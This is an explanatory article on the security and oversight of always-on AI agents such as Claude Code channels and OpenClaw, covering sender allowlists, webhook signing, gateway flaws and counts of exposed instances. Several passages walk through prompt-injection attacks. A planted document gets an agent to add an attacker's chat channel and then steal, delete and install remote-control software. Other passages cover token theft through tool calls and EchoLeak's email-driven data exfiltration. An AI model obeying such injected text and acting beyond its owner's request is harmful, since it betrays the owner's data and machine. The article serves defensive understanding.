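# Always-on AI agents that act on incoming messages: security, privacy and oversight

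## What is an always-on agent, and how does an outside message reach it?

An always-on agent is a language model with tools that keeps running and can start work on an incoming event without its owner present. The event may be a chat message, an email, or an automatic alert that software has failed. Two typical uses are an assistant that works on people's own computers and takes requests they text from a phone, and a technical helper that investigates failures as they come in. In both cases, text from outside reaches a program that can run commands and read private files, possibly when nobody is watching.

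A language model is a program that, on its own, can only continue text. It becomes an agent when a second program gives it tools, which are actions such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message. The second program sends the model all the text so far, and the model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. A turn is one run of this loop, from an input to a finished response. The context is all the text the model receives at each step, and a session is one continuing conversation with everything accumulated in it.

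The owner is the person who set the agent up and whose accounts, files and authority it uses. When the agent runs a command on the owner's laptop, the operating system normally treats that command as if the owner had typed it.

With an ordinary coding assistant, the owner types a request, reads the reply and types another. The agent uses the authority of the person who wrote the instruction, and that person is at the keyboard. Once an event can start a turn, someone other than the owner may have written the instruction, and the owner may be away. The sender, meaning the person or system that an incoming message comes from, may be a colleague, a stranger or a machine. The sender may not have written all of the content, since an email can quote a third party and an error report can quote a log file.

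An inbound channel is any route by which outside text enters the agent's session, such as a chat bot, a mailbox watch or a webhook. A webhook is an HTTP request (the kind of message a browser sends to a web server) that one service automatically sends to another when something happens. Webhooks often carry monitoring events, which are automatic reports from software about its own state, such as an error, an alert or a failed build.

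### Claude Code channels

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which a developer can run in a terminal on their own machine. Its channels feature, a research preview, lets outside events enter a session that the developer already has open. Each channel is a small local server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data.

1. The owner starts Claude Code and names the channel on the command line. Claude Code launches the channel server as a subprocess on the same machine. An entry in a configuration file does not suffice, because the owner has to opt in again for each session.
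2. The server collects outside text. For Telegram and Discord it polls, which means that it keeps asking the platform for new messages, so the owner's machine needs no public web address. For webhooks it listens on a local port (a numbered entry point for network connections) and accepts what other systems post there.
3. The server hands the text to Claude Code, which wraps it in a tag. The tag carries the server's name and any extra fields that the server supplied, such as the identifier of a chat.
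4. The tagged text joins the session, and the model responds to it with whatever tools the session has.

Events queue up and enter the session in order. If several arrive while the model is busy, Claude Code delivers them together on the next turn and the model handles them as a group, according to Anthropic's instructions for building channels. One turn can therefore contain both a monitoring alert and a chat message from someone other than the owner, coming after the owner's unfinished work in the same session. An owner who wants to keep two streams of events separate has to run two sessions.

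Some channels are one-way and only forward alerts. A two-way channel also gives the model a reply tool, which takes a chat identifier and a text and posts the text to the chat platform. The owner's terminal shows the incoming message, but for the reply it shows only the tool call and a confirmation such as "sent".

Claude Code receives events only while a session is open, so Anthropic advises people who want it always on to run it in a background process or a persistent terminal. If the session has not loaded the channel, or an organisation's policy blocks it, Claude Code drops the event and returns no error to the server.

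Permission prompts are another obstacle to running an agent unattended. A permission prompt is a request that a human allow or deny one tool call before it runs. If nobody is at the terminal when one appears, the session waits. Some channels can forward the prompt to the owner's phone. A command-line flag can also skip most prompts, but Anthropic recommends it only for environments that the owner trusts.

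### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects chat apps to an AI agent on hardware that the owner controls. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, develops it. Its central component is the gateway, a long-running program that connects chat platforms and webhooks to the agent. According to OpenClaw, a single gateway process serves Discord, Signal, Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp and other apps at once and keeps track of every session. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one gateway per host, which the operating system restarts automatically if it stops. OpenClaw receives events through this background service, whereas Claude Code adds them to a session that a developer already has open.

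The gateway can also send different events to different sessions, which Claude Code channels do not do. The table gives the usual defaults.

| Route | What starts a turn | Where the text arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct chat message | A message to the bot | The agent's main session, which all direct messages share |
| Group chat | A message in the group | A session for that group |
| Webhook, "wake" type | An HTTP request with a secret token | The main session |
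| Webhook, "agent" type | An HTTP request with a secret token | A fresh session for each request |
| Gmail watch | New mail in the inbox | A separate session for each message |
| IMAP watch (other mail providers) | New mail from an allowed sender | A separate session for each message |
| Scheduled job | A time, an interval, or the output or end of another program | A fresh session, the main session, or a run tied to the conversation that created the job |
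| Heartbeat | Every 30 minutes | The main session |

OpenClaw ships with webhooks switched off. OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks* specifies that an owner who turns them on must choose a token, which every request must carry in a header. The wake endpoint queues a short notice for the main session and can request immediate handling. The agent endpoint submits a complete request and starts a separate run. Owners can define additional endpoints that convert a particular service's format into a wake or agent request. The gateway normally responds to the sending service once it has admitted the run, so the response confirms that the agent accepted the job but doesn't include the outcome.

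When an email arrives, the Gmail watcher passes on part of the message body with the notification. The default limit in OpenClaw's *Webhooks* is 20,000 bytes per message, enough for roughly 3,000 words of English from the sender. OpenClaw's *IMAP email trigger*, for other mailboxes, is more guarded. The owner must configure a restricted "reader" agent before turning the watch on, and each allowed message goes to its own isolated session.

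Scheduled jobs run inside the gateway process, outside the model. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the gateway stores them in a database, so they survive a restart. When an owner makes similar requests several times, the agent offers to schedule the task and creates the job if the owner confirms.

OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes five kinds of schedule. Three are based on time (a single moment, a fixed interval or a calendar rule), and two are based on a program's activity (the end of a watched program, or a stream of output lines from a program that keeps running). An owner can also attach a small script that checks a condition, as often as every 30 seconds, and starts the model only when the condition holds. In one example, the script compares the test status of a proposed code change with the status at the last check and starts the agent if it has changed. Because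 the gateway runs this check itself, no outside service has to contact it.

A heartbeat is a periodic automatic turn in which the agent checks for things to do. Earlier versions of OpenClaw ran heartbeats through a separate mechanism that read a checklist from a file named HEARTBEAT.md. Under OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the heartbeat has become an ordinary scheduled job. First setup creates a job named "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval. It uses the agent's main conversation, waits until the agent is idle and reports to the owner by direct message. A heartbeat carries no outside message, but if the checklist includes checking the inbox, a stranger's email can enter the main conversation on a turn that nobody requested.

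In isolated scheduled and webhook runs, OpenClaw tells the model that no one is present to clarify or approve, so its last reply must be the finished result, not a question. An owner can also leave standing orders, which OpenClaw's *Automation* describes as permanent authority for defined programs of work. The gateway loads the files containing these orders into every session.

Other developers offer parts of the same arrangement. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which handles operational work on cloud systems, has scheduled tasks and webhook endpoints that alerting systems and build pipelines can call, according to Microsoft's *Automation*. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, runs scheduled jobs in fresh sessions with no memory of the current chat. In one pattern from Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*, a script fetches a web page and compares it with the last version,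 and the script's output becomes context for the agent. ZeroClaw, another agent program, accepts incoming email but refuses every sender until the owner lists allowed senders, according to ZeroClaw's *Email*.

### One failed-build alert, from request to command

Anthropic's worked example for channels is an alert from a continuous integration (CI) service, which software teams commonly use to build and test each change to their code. A one-way webhook server receives the alert on port 8788. The example is simple enough for a reader to follow the alert's text through every component that handles it.

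1. A developer submits a change and the build fails. The developer may be the owner, a colleague or, in an open-source project, a stranger. That person wrote the commit message, the names of any new tests and, indirectly, much of the error output. The CI service runs the build under its own account, so the owner's authority plays no part yet.
2. The CI service posts an alert to the port. In the example it reads "build failed on main", followed by a link to the failed run. The service's template supplies the fixed words, though a fuller alert could copy in the commit message or lines from the log. The basic example demands no credentials from the caller and forwards every request body it receives, so anything that can reach the port can do what the CI service does. Anthropic tells developers to add a check on the sender before they expose such a channel.
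3. The channel server passes the body to Claude Code, and Claude Code adds the tag. The owner wrote or installed this server, and it runs under the owner's account. The words inside the tag are still those of the CI service, or of whoever sent the request.
4. The model receives the event as part of its context. The same context holds Anthropic's instructions, a short instruction text from the channel server about what events to expect, the owner's earlier requests and the contents of files that the agent has opened. If the owner is away, no human has read the alert at this point.
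5. The model writes a tool call, for instance to list the files in the project. The model is the author of this command, and the alert is the reason for it.
6. Claude Code runs the command with the owner's authority on the owner's machine. Listing files only reads, so it needs no approval. A tool call that does need approval would open a permission prompt and wait.

Text that entered with no authority has therefore led, a few steps later, to a command that runs with the owner's authority. Every step worked as intended, and the owner set up the channel to get this behaviour. The alert in this example is about as harmless as an alert can be, since it contains only a few fixed words and a link. But if the agent opens the link to find out what went wrong, it will read the build log, which contains text that the developer from step 1 could influence.

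OpenClaw would handle the same alert differently depending on the endpoint. On the agent endpoint, the CI service must present the token, the alert opens a fresh session, and OpenClaw surrounds the text with a notice that it comes from outside. On the wake endpoint, the alert enters the main session as a trusted system event without that notice, so OpenClaw tells owners to use this endpoint only for short notices that they control. The script that checks test status is safer on this point because the owner's code writes the message from a few status words and includes none of the contributor's text, though the agent may still read that text when it investigates.

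In all of these variants, the agent runs the eventual command with the owner's authority. The token establishes that the caller may start a run, and the notice identifies the source of the text for the model. According to OpenClaw, the wrapping does not reduce the agent's tools or its access to the workspace. The design assumes one trusted operator per gateway, and OpenClaw advises people who do not trust one another to use separate gateways with separate credentials.

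### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker addresses the agent, for example by writing to a chat bot that answers everyone. It is indirect when the text sits in content that the owner only wanted the model to read, such as a web page, a quoted email or the build log above. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* notes that the danger remains even if only the owner can message a chat bot, because the bot will still read things that other people wrote.

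The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. Early the next year, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, which showed that instructions on a web page could take over Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They had already considered that an attacker might send the text directly, for instance by emailing an automated assistant, instead of leaving it somewhere to be found. An always-on agent makes delivery much easier because it is designed to accept messages.

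Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. The comparison is useful mostly for showing how the two attacks differ, because SQL injection has a dependable remedy. A programmer can send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

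A language model has no such second slot, because it takes in one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and computes the next token from all of them. The markers that divide the owner's words from a tool's output are also tokens in that sequence. Developers train models to give more weight to some parts than to others. This training works to a considerable extent, but it produces only a tendency, and nothing in the model's structure prevents a sentence in a log file from affecting the next tool call.

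It is also hard to decide what a strict barrier should block, because the owner wants the log to affect the next tool call. If the log reports a missing software library, the agent should probably install it, but a hostile contributor can doctor a log to report a missing library, and the two logs look much the same. To tell them apart, the model has to judge the source and the request from the same text that the attacker is writing.

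OpenClaw labels outside text by putting boundary markers around it and adding a note that the source is external. It also deletes strings that popular open models use to mark where a system instruction or an assistant's reply begins. Some programs for running models on one's own hardware interpret these strings as real markers even in the middle of an email, so an attacker could forge a passage that appears to come from the system. OpenClaw presents the deletion as a fix for this trick alone and still recommends sender lists, approvals and a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach). The tag around a Claude Code event is also a label. It gives the model good evidence of where the text came from, but the model still has to act on that evidence correctly every time.

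### The lethal trifecta

The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, a single hostile message can get it to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model fully obeys the attacker.

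Always-on agents tend to have all three, mostly because of the features that make them useful. They usually have access to private data from the start. Anthropic says an advantage of channels is that the work runs on the owner's machine and uses the owner's real files. The inbound channel then brings in untrusted content, though a private chat that only the owner can write to adds little by itself. A mailbox watch accepts text from anyone who knows the address unless the owner restricts it.

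Data can leave through the agent's reply tool. If replies can go only to the owner's private chat, an attacker who gets the agent to post a password there gains nothing, because the attacker cannot read it. The risk is larger when the reply goes to a group, when the attacker is the one chatting with the bot, or when the agent can choose among recipients. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, agents that have its message tool can by default send to other conversations and even to other chat platforms, and an owner who wants to prevent this has to configure the restriction.

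An agent without a reply tool may still be able to send data out. A one-way alert channel gives the agent no way to reply, but an agent that can run shell commands on a machine with an internet connection can use one to upload a file. OpenClaw's webhooks have a setting that stops the gateway from announcing the result of a run, but OpenClaw warns that the setting does not limit the agent's tools, which may well include sending messages.

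The trifecta is also a test only for data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to delete a project or secretly change a project's code doesn't need a way to send data out. Untrusted content and the power to run commands are enough.

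## Who can put text in front of the agent?

Outside text can come in through an inbound channel, where software checks each sender against a list or asks for a secret. It can also come in through the gateway's network port, which the owner uses to administer the agent. A stranger who gets in through that port can act as the owner and bypass the rules for chat senders. According to OpenClaw, in most failures somebody simply messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked. It advises deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where the agent may act, and assuming throughout that someone can manipulate the model.

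### Allowlists and pairing

An allowlist is a list of the only senders whose messages the agent accepts. Ordinary code checks the sender against the list before the message reaches the model, so an unlisted sender can't persuade the model to let a message through. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends a sender check in the channel server, which handles each message before the model sees it.

An allowlist works best with the identifier that the chat platform assigns to each account. On Telegram, this is a long number that few people know. Pairing saves the owner from looking it up. In OpenClaw, pairing works as follows.

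1. An unknown person writes to the bot. OpenClaw replies with a short code and does not process the message.
2. The person passes the code to the owner, ideally by some other route, such as a phone call.
3. The owner approves the code on the command line. OpenClaw writes the account's identifier to a file of approved senders, which it combines with any list in the configuration.

According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, a code expires after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests by default. A stranger who keeps writing does not get another code until a new request is created. These limits prevent strangers from flooding the owner with requests, though three strangers could presumably delay a genuine request until their codes expire.

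Pairing confirms that the owner approved an account, but not who is using it, so an attacker who later takes over the account also passes the check. Claude Code's Telegram and Discord channels also use pairing to build their lists of allowed senders. Its iMessage channel reads the owner's addresses from the Messages database and allows messages from them, and the owner adds anyone else by hand.

OpenClaw applies one of four policies to direct messages on each channel.

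| Policy | What happens when a stranger writes |
|---|---|
| Pairing (usual default) | The stranger gets a code, and the message waits for approval |
| Allowlist | OpenClaw blocks the message and sends no code |
| Open | OpenClaw accepts the message |
| Disabled | OpenClaw ignores all direct messages, including those from people the owner knows |

The open policy works only if the owner has also put an asterisk, meaning "everyone", on the allowlist, so the owner has to deliberately choose two settings to make a bot public.

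OpenClaw warns that anyone who can message an agent with tools can direct those tools with the agent's permissions. Giving each sender a separate session keeps their conversations apart but does not reduce what any of them can make the agent do.

### Group chats

A group chat message carries one identifier for the sender and another for the room. Suppose an owner adds an agent to a room of 50 people and wants it to obey only the owner. If the channel server checks the room's identifier, all 50 people can start a turn that uses the owner's authority, and so can anyone who joins later, without any action by the owner. The server can restrict this to the owner by checking the sender's identifier instead.

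Anthropic's example code checks the sender's identifier for this reason. A developer could easily miss the mistake in testing, because in a private conversation with the bot both checks admit the same person.

OpenClaw controls separately which groups the bot accepts and which members may trigger it. Groups can also have a mention rule, under which the bot responds only if a message names it or replies to it. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, the system checks the lists of allowed groups and members before the mention rule, so an unlisted member can't trigger the bot by replying to one of its messages. A mention rule on its own mostly prevents accidental triggers, because anyone in the group can type the bot's name.

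In May 2026, OpenClaw described open groups as a last resort unless the owner fully trusted every member. Its newer guidance treats an open group as normal in a private room of colleagues, friends or family, and recommends sender lists or mention rules where strangers can join or post. This is reasonable as long as somebody controls the membership, because anyone in an open group can put text in front of the agent. Even a strict sender list controls only who can start a turn, and by default the agent may still see text from unlisted members when an allowed sender quotes it.

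### Why names make bad identifiers

Several of OpenClaw's channels once accepted a changeable name in place of the platform's identifier. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 OpenClaw security advisories (notices that describe a flaw and usually its fix) from 31 January to 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the channels and 121 the gateway's network interface, together just over half. In an earlier set of 35 channel advisories, 13 stemmed from allowlists that relied on changeable names, 10 from faulty webhook authentication, and 12 from channels that leaked credentials or let injected content through.

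The simplest example is the flaw in the Nextcloud Talk channel. Nextcloud gives each account a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw accepted a sender if either was on the allowlist. If the owner had allowed "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and pass the check without special privileges. The fix was to compare only the permanent identifier with the allowlist.

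No two Telegram accounts can have the same username at the same time, but a user can give up a username and somebody else can then claim it. An owner who allowed "@alice" would have admitted the new holder. OpenClaw's developers had a passing test that confirmed the bot accepted listed usernames in groups. The fix reversed the test, which now confirms that the bot blocks them.

OpenClaw also gave owners a repair command that looks up each listed username and replaces it with the account's number. The command finds whoever currently holds the username, so if a contact had already lost theirs, the owner would need to correct the entry by hand.

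Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repeated error to how developers built the channels. Each of the 15 affected platforms had its own code for identifying senders, and no shared function enforced the use of permanent identifiers. Their explanation is convincing because the same error appeared on platforms with quite different interfaces, and the two repairs above mostly deleted code. OpenClaw still offers name matching on Discord, Slack, Microsoft Teams and several other platforms, but only through settings whose names begin with "dangerously".

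A list of correct identifiers can also fail if the code that applies it is wrong. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's BlueBubbles channel, which connects to iMessage. When the allowlist was empty, the pairing and allowlist restrictions had no effect, so remote attackers could send the bot direct messages. An empty allowlist can mean that nobody is allowed or that everyone is. OpenClaw still uses the second meaning for slash commands (typed instructions to the program itself), so commands are effectively open on any channel with an empty allowlist.

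The allowlist also needs protection from unauthorized changes. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a chat command that edited allowlists without checking for administrator rights, so a caller with ordinary write access could permanently change who was allowed in. The recommended fix is to check for those rights before the command writes anything.

### Webhooks

The sender of a webhook is usually a machine without a chat account, so the receiver needs another way to recognise it. The weakest method is to accept the identity stated in the request without verifying it. Anthropic's fuller sample channel checks a header called X-Sender, which any caller can set to any value. This is enough for a demonstration on one machine but would not protect a public address.

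OpenClaw's webhooks require a bearer token, a secret string that the caller includes in each request. The token proves only that the caller has it, so anyone who copies it from a log or a configuration file can send whatever text they like until the owner replaces it.

A signature ties the proof to the text. The two sides share a secret key *k*, which the sender never transmits. For a request with body *m*, sent at time *t*, the sender computes

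*s* = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, *t* + *m*)

where + joins the two pieces of text and HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. The sender transmits *t*, *m* and *s*. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and accepts the request only if the codes match. Changing one character of the body produces a different code, and nobody can practically compute the right code without the key. A match therefore shows that someone with the key produced exactly this text. An attacker who intercepts a signed request cannot alter it or write a new one.

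The attacker can still resend the same request with its valid signature. If the request was to restart a server, each copy could trigger another restart. To prevent such replays, the receiver can reject any request with a timestamp more than, say, five minutes old. The signature covers the timestamp, so the attacker cannot change it without invalidating the signature. The receiver can also store the unique number of each request it accepts for those five minutes and reject repeats. Many services resend a webhook when they get no reply, so storing the numbers also stops the agent from doing a genuine job twice. These checks would add little with a bearer token, because an attacker who captured a request would have the token and could write new requests.

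A signature doesn't show that the text is harmless. In the failed-build example, the CI service would sign an alert containing a stranger's commit message just as it signs any other. OpenClaw therefore tells owners to treat webhook content as untrusted even when it comes from systems they control.

The webhook flaws that Suwansathit and colleagues describe are mostly missing or skipped checks. The channel for Telnyx, a telephone and messaging service, did not verify signatures. The channel for Twilio, a similar service, had an exception for requests that seemed to come from the same machine, an option the channel's documentation called "less secure". The Telegram channel skipped verification when it should not have. The general fix was to verify every request and remove the exceptions.

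### How a gateway came to trust the internet

The Twilio exception relied on the assumption that loopback connections can be trusted, which also caused trouble in the gateway. Programs on the same computer can connect to each other through its loopback address, normally 127.0.0.1. If a program listens only on that address, other machines can't connect to it directly, so treating loopback connections as the owner's own seems safe. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's gateway exempted them from strict authentication by default.

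Owners who wanted to reach the agent from elsewhere often put it behind a reverse proxy, a web server that accepts outside requests and passes them to another program. The exemption failed in this setup.

1. A stranger connects to the proxy, which listens on a public address.
2. The proxy opens its own connection to the gateway at 127.0.0.1 and forwards the request.
3. The gateway looks at where the connection came from and sees its own machine.
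4. The gateway treats the stranger as a local user.

Each program behaved normally, and the owner may have noticed only that remote access now worked. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report for the security company Bitsight, found this to be one of two common ways around the gateway's restrictions on remote access. The other was a setting that turned off device checks for the control page, the web page where the owner runs the agent. According to Cruz, the proxy route could leave an instance with no authentication at all. Versions released before the project became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026 could also run without a password or token, and people kept installing them after that date.

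The fix uses a header in which a proxy records the original caller's address. If the gateway receives such a header from a proxy the owner has not listed as trusted, it no longer treats the connection as local. If authentication is also off, it rejects the connection. The proxy must overwrite any address the caller supplied in that header, because otherwise a stranger could write the local address, 127.0.0.1, there.

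OpenClaw now requires authentication by default and refuses connections if the owner has not configured any. Its setup program creates a token even for a gateway that listens only on loopback.

### Theft of the gateway token

A token helps only while the owner alone has it. Suwansathit and colleagues traced how an attacker could have stolen one through the agent's own tools. Some tools accepted a gateway address as a parameter, and OpenClaw did not check where it pointed. If a tool call gave the address of the attacker's server, OpenClaw would send the token there as soon as it tried to connect. Someone who could only send the agent chat messages could therefore gain administrator access by getting the model to make one such call.

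The attacker could then log in to the real gateway and use a remote command to rewrite the list of programs the agent may run without approval. They could add any program to the list and then run it on the owner's machine. *A Security Analysis* derives this chain from the code before and after the fixes and does not report that anyone used it in an attack. The fixes restrict the address to the local gateway and any remote gateway the owner has configured, and remove the remote command for changing the approval list. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, says a stolen token is so serious because the gateway handles both authentication and control over execution.

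A web link could have a similar effect. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a flaw (CVE-2026-25253) that let a malicious page take over the agent within milliseconds of one click. The attack connected to the local gateway, changed the agent's configuration, and could then turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host. *Uncovering Security Threats* reports that the link made the victim's browser connect to the attacker's gateway and hand over the token. The two accounts are consistent if the attacker first took the token and then used it on the local gateway. Making the gateway listen only on loopback would not have helped, because the victim's browser runs on the same machine.

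Researchers found these flaws by reading code. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* 2026) studied what users and developers reported in 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues from OpenClaw's public code repository. They matched the reports to standard categories of software weakness and found them concentrated in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. The reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities, but they suggest that poor access control also causes problems for people who run OpenClaw. Of the 180 issues, 137 were closed when Akhond and colleagues collected them.

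### How many gateways were exposed?

Several companies tried to count the gateways that strangers could reach over the internet, and each counted something different. Bitsight scanned the whole internet daily from 27 January to 8 February 2026, probing port 18789, OpenClaw's default. The total counts every distinct instance seen over that period, so fewer were probably online on any one day. The scan would also miss instances behind a proxy on another port, the setup most likely to lack authentication.

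Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted web pages with the control page's title. The search ran a day after the final name change but used only the earlier titles, so it would have missed the newest installations.

SecurityScorecard, a security-rating company that published *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, ran a live dashboard that updated every 15 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives an exact count from the dashboard and notes that the instances shared a smaller number of internet addresses. For later in the year, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports a new Censys scan, and Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* lists observations by country, from which readers can estimate a total.

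| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Distinct instances on the default port over the whole period | More than 30,000 |
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages with either of two older titles | 21,639 |
| Early February | Infosecurity Magazine, from SecurityScorecard | Instances, and the addresses they used | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses |
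| 31 March | CyberDesserts, from Censys | Live instances that answered a probe that day | 63,070 |
| June | Bitsight | Observations | About 96,000 |
| July | Bitsight | Observations | About 70,000 |

Other published totals are much higher. The February news report *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* took its number from SecurityScorecard's dashboard, where the count had kept rising. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats reports of more than 500,000 exposed instances in late March, about eight times the Censys figure for the end of that month. The Censys figure deserves more weight because it counts machines that answered a probe on a known day.

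The table doesn't show a trend because the methods differ from row to row. CyberDesserts says exposure peaked in February and had fallen sharply by the end of March. Bitsight's two totals come from the same series and suggest that exposure fell by roughly a quarter between June and July, with more than half of the drop in China.

An exposed instance is one that responds to a scan and looks like OpenClaw. It may still require a strong token, and the scan doesn't show what the agent can reach or whether an attacker has got in. SecurityScorecard also estimated the share of instances with known flaws, but the published figures differ. Its own article gives 35.4%, while Infosecurity Magazine and SiliconANGLE (2026) give 63%. SiliconANGLE adds that 12,812 instances were open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on them. That is 32% of the instances or 45% of the addresses,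 so it doesn't explain the 63% figure.

The company also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches. This does not show that the attackers came in through OpenClaw, since the same machine or address may have had other problems.

However, some instances were certainly open to strangers. MITRE reports that a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control interfaces on 25 January 2026. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher also typed requests into the chat interface, which got the agent to use its skills (add-on instructions and programs) and gave the researcher full administrator rights inside the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran. MITRE does not say how many of the interfaces allowed this.

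Cruz tried to enter only Bitsight's own instance. Its gateway accepted the single letter "a" as a token, so switching on authentication did not guarantee safety. He also quotes the operators of a honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks, who saw the first probes on OpenClaw's port within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, while the more sophisticated ones ignored the model and attacked the gateway's interface directly.

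Accounts differ on whether OpenClaw's defaults caused the exposure. SiliconANGLE, reporting SecurityScorecard's findings, says the program accepted connections from all networks by default, while Censys says it listened only locally. The installation method probably explains at least part of the disagreement. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, a regular installation listens on loopback, but container images accept outside connections by default and need authentication. Docker, the most common container program, can also route outside traffic around firewall rules that the owner believes are blocking the port. *ASTELD* lists Docker misconfiguration among the causes of exposure, along with cloud hosting and owners who chose to open the gateway.

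Most of OpenClaw's chat channels now reply to unknown senders with a pairing code and accept messages only from listed groups, usually only when the message mentions the agent. A few workplace channels, such as ClickClack, accept messages from every workspace member by default, so the owner doesn't approve each sender.

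## Why is checking the sender not enough?

A sender check shows who delivered a message, but someone else may have written the text that the model acts on. For example, a signed build alert can include a stranger's commit message, and services compile many other automatic notifications from text that other people typed.

A common example is an issue on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. Users post issues on a project's page to report bugs or make requests, and GitHub can notify an agent of each new one.

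| Incoming content | What a check can establish | Who may have written the text |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Which domain's mail server signed the message | The sender, or anyone the sender quotes or forwards |
| Shared document | Which account shared it | Anyone who could edit it |
| Notice of a new GitHub issue | That GitHub sent the notice | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Support ticket | That the ticket system sent it | Any customer |
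| Error report or log | That the monitoring service sent it | Anyone whose input caused an error |

Knowing the author would help in some of these cases, but often the agent's job is to read what strangers write. An agent that sorts bug reports would be of little use if it accepted reports only from the project's own developers. As with the build log, the owner wants the stranger's text to have some influence but doesn't want the stranger to choose which commands run. Security researchers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority gets it to use its own authority for them.

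### Who can start a turn, and whose text comes along

OpenClaw has separate settings for these two questions. Trigger authorisation covers who can start a turn, through the sender lists, group lists and mention rules described above. Context visibility covers what extra text the gateway adds to the model's input along with the triggering message, which can include the message the sender replied to, earlier messages in the thread and details of a forwarded message.

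Suppose an agent sits in a group chat where only Alice may trigger it. Mallory posts a long message with instructions for the agent in the middle. Nothing happens, because Mallory can't trigger the agent. Then Alice replies to Mallory's message and asks the agent to summarise it. Alice passes the check, and by default OpenClaw gives the model Mallory's message along with Alice's request.

An owner can change this for a whole channel or for one conversation.

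| Setting | What the model receives when Alice replies to Mallory |
|---|---|
| "all" (default) | Alice's request, Mallory's message and any other extra text from the thread |
| "allowlist" | Alice's request, plus extra text from listed people only |
| "allowlist_quote" | The same as "allowlist", plus the one message that Alice explicitly quoted |

The "allowlist" setting keeps Mallory's text out, but then the agent can't see the message it was asked to summarise. The "allowlist_quote" setting lets that message through so the agent can summarise it, but this also lets the attack through. The setting still helps because it keeps out everything else that strangers wrote in the thread. Presumably, none of the settings would help if Alice pasted Mallory's text into her own message, since the chat platform would attribute all of it to Alice.

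The same thing happens with documents, emails, issues and logs, and researchers have worked out an attack for each. Most of these attacks are demonstrations. Only the attack on the coding tool Cline is linked to a real intrusion, and the intruder's first step is uncertain.

### A document that opened a new chat channel

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* demonstrates an attack through a document. In the scenario, an employee installs OpenClaw on a work computer, with a model such as GPT-5.2, and talks to it through the company's Slack workspace. The employee also connects the agent to the company's Google account so it can read email, calendars and documents.

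The attacker's document begins with ordinary business text and has instructions for the agent further down. When the agent processes the document for a task from the employee, it also adds a Telegram bot as a new chat channel, which the employee did not request. It connects the bot using a token that the attacker created beforehand and puts the attacker's account on the channel's allowlist.

From then on the attacker can write to the agent directly. In the demonstration, the attacker had the agent find files on the employee's machine, send their contents to an outside server and delete the originals. The attacker then had it install a conventional remote-control program, which gave access to the computer without going through the agent. Zenity Labs also altered a file that OpenClaw loads into every session, so that the attacker kept control even after the Telegram channel was removed.

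No sender check failed. The employee's own request started the first turn. The injected text then got the attacker's account onto the allowlist, so the check accepted the attacker's later messages.

Zenity Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to approve anything, though the agent does have to process the document. The researchers withheld the exact text and did not report a fix. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, the agent's configuration tool can now change only a short list of settings for prompts, models and mention rules, which should stop it from adding a chat channel. Whether this would stop the demonstrated attack depends on how the agent made the change, which Zenity Labs does not specify. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the host without approval, so an agent following injected instructions could perhaps edit the configuration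 file directly.

### Email

EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is the best-known attack by email. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails, files and chats.

1. The attacker sends the worker an email. Its instructions seem to address the human reader, which helps the email past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. The worker doesn't need to open it.
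2. The worker later asks Copilot a question on a related subject. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email, Copilot puts confidential text from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The worker's browser loads the image automatically and so sends the text out. Copilot's page blocked images from unknown sites, but the researchers found a Microsoft service that the page trusted and that would pass the request on.

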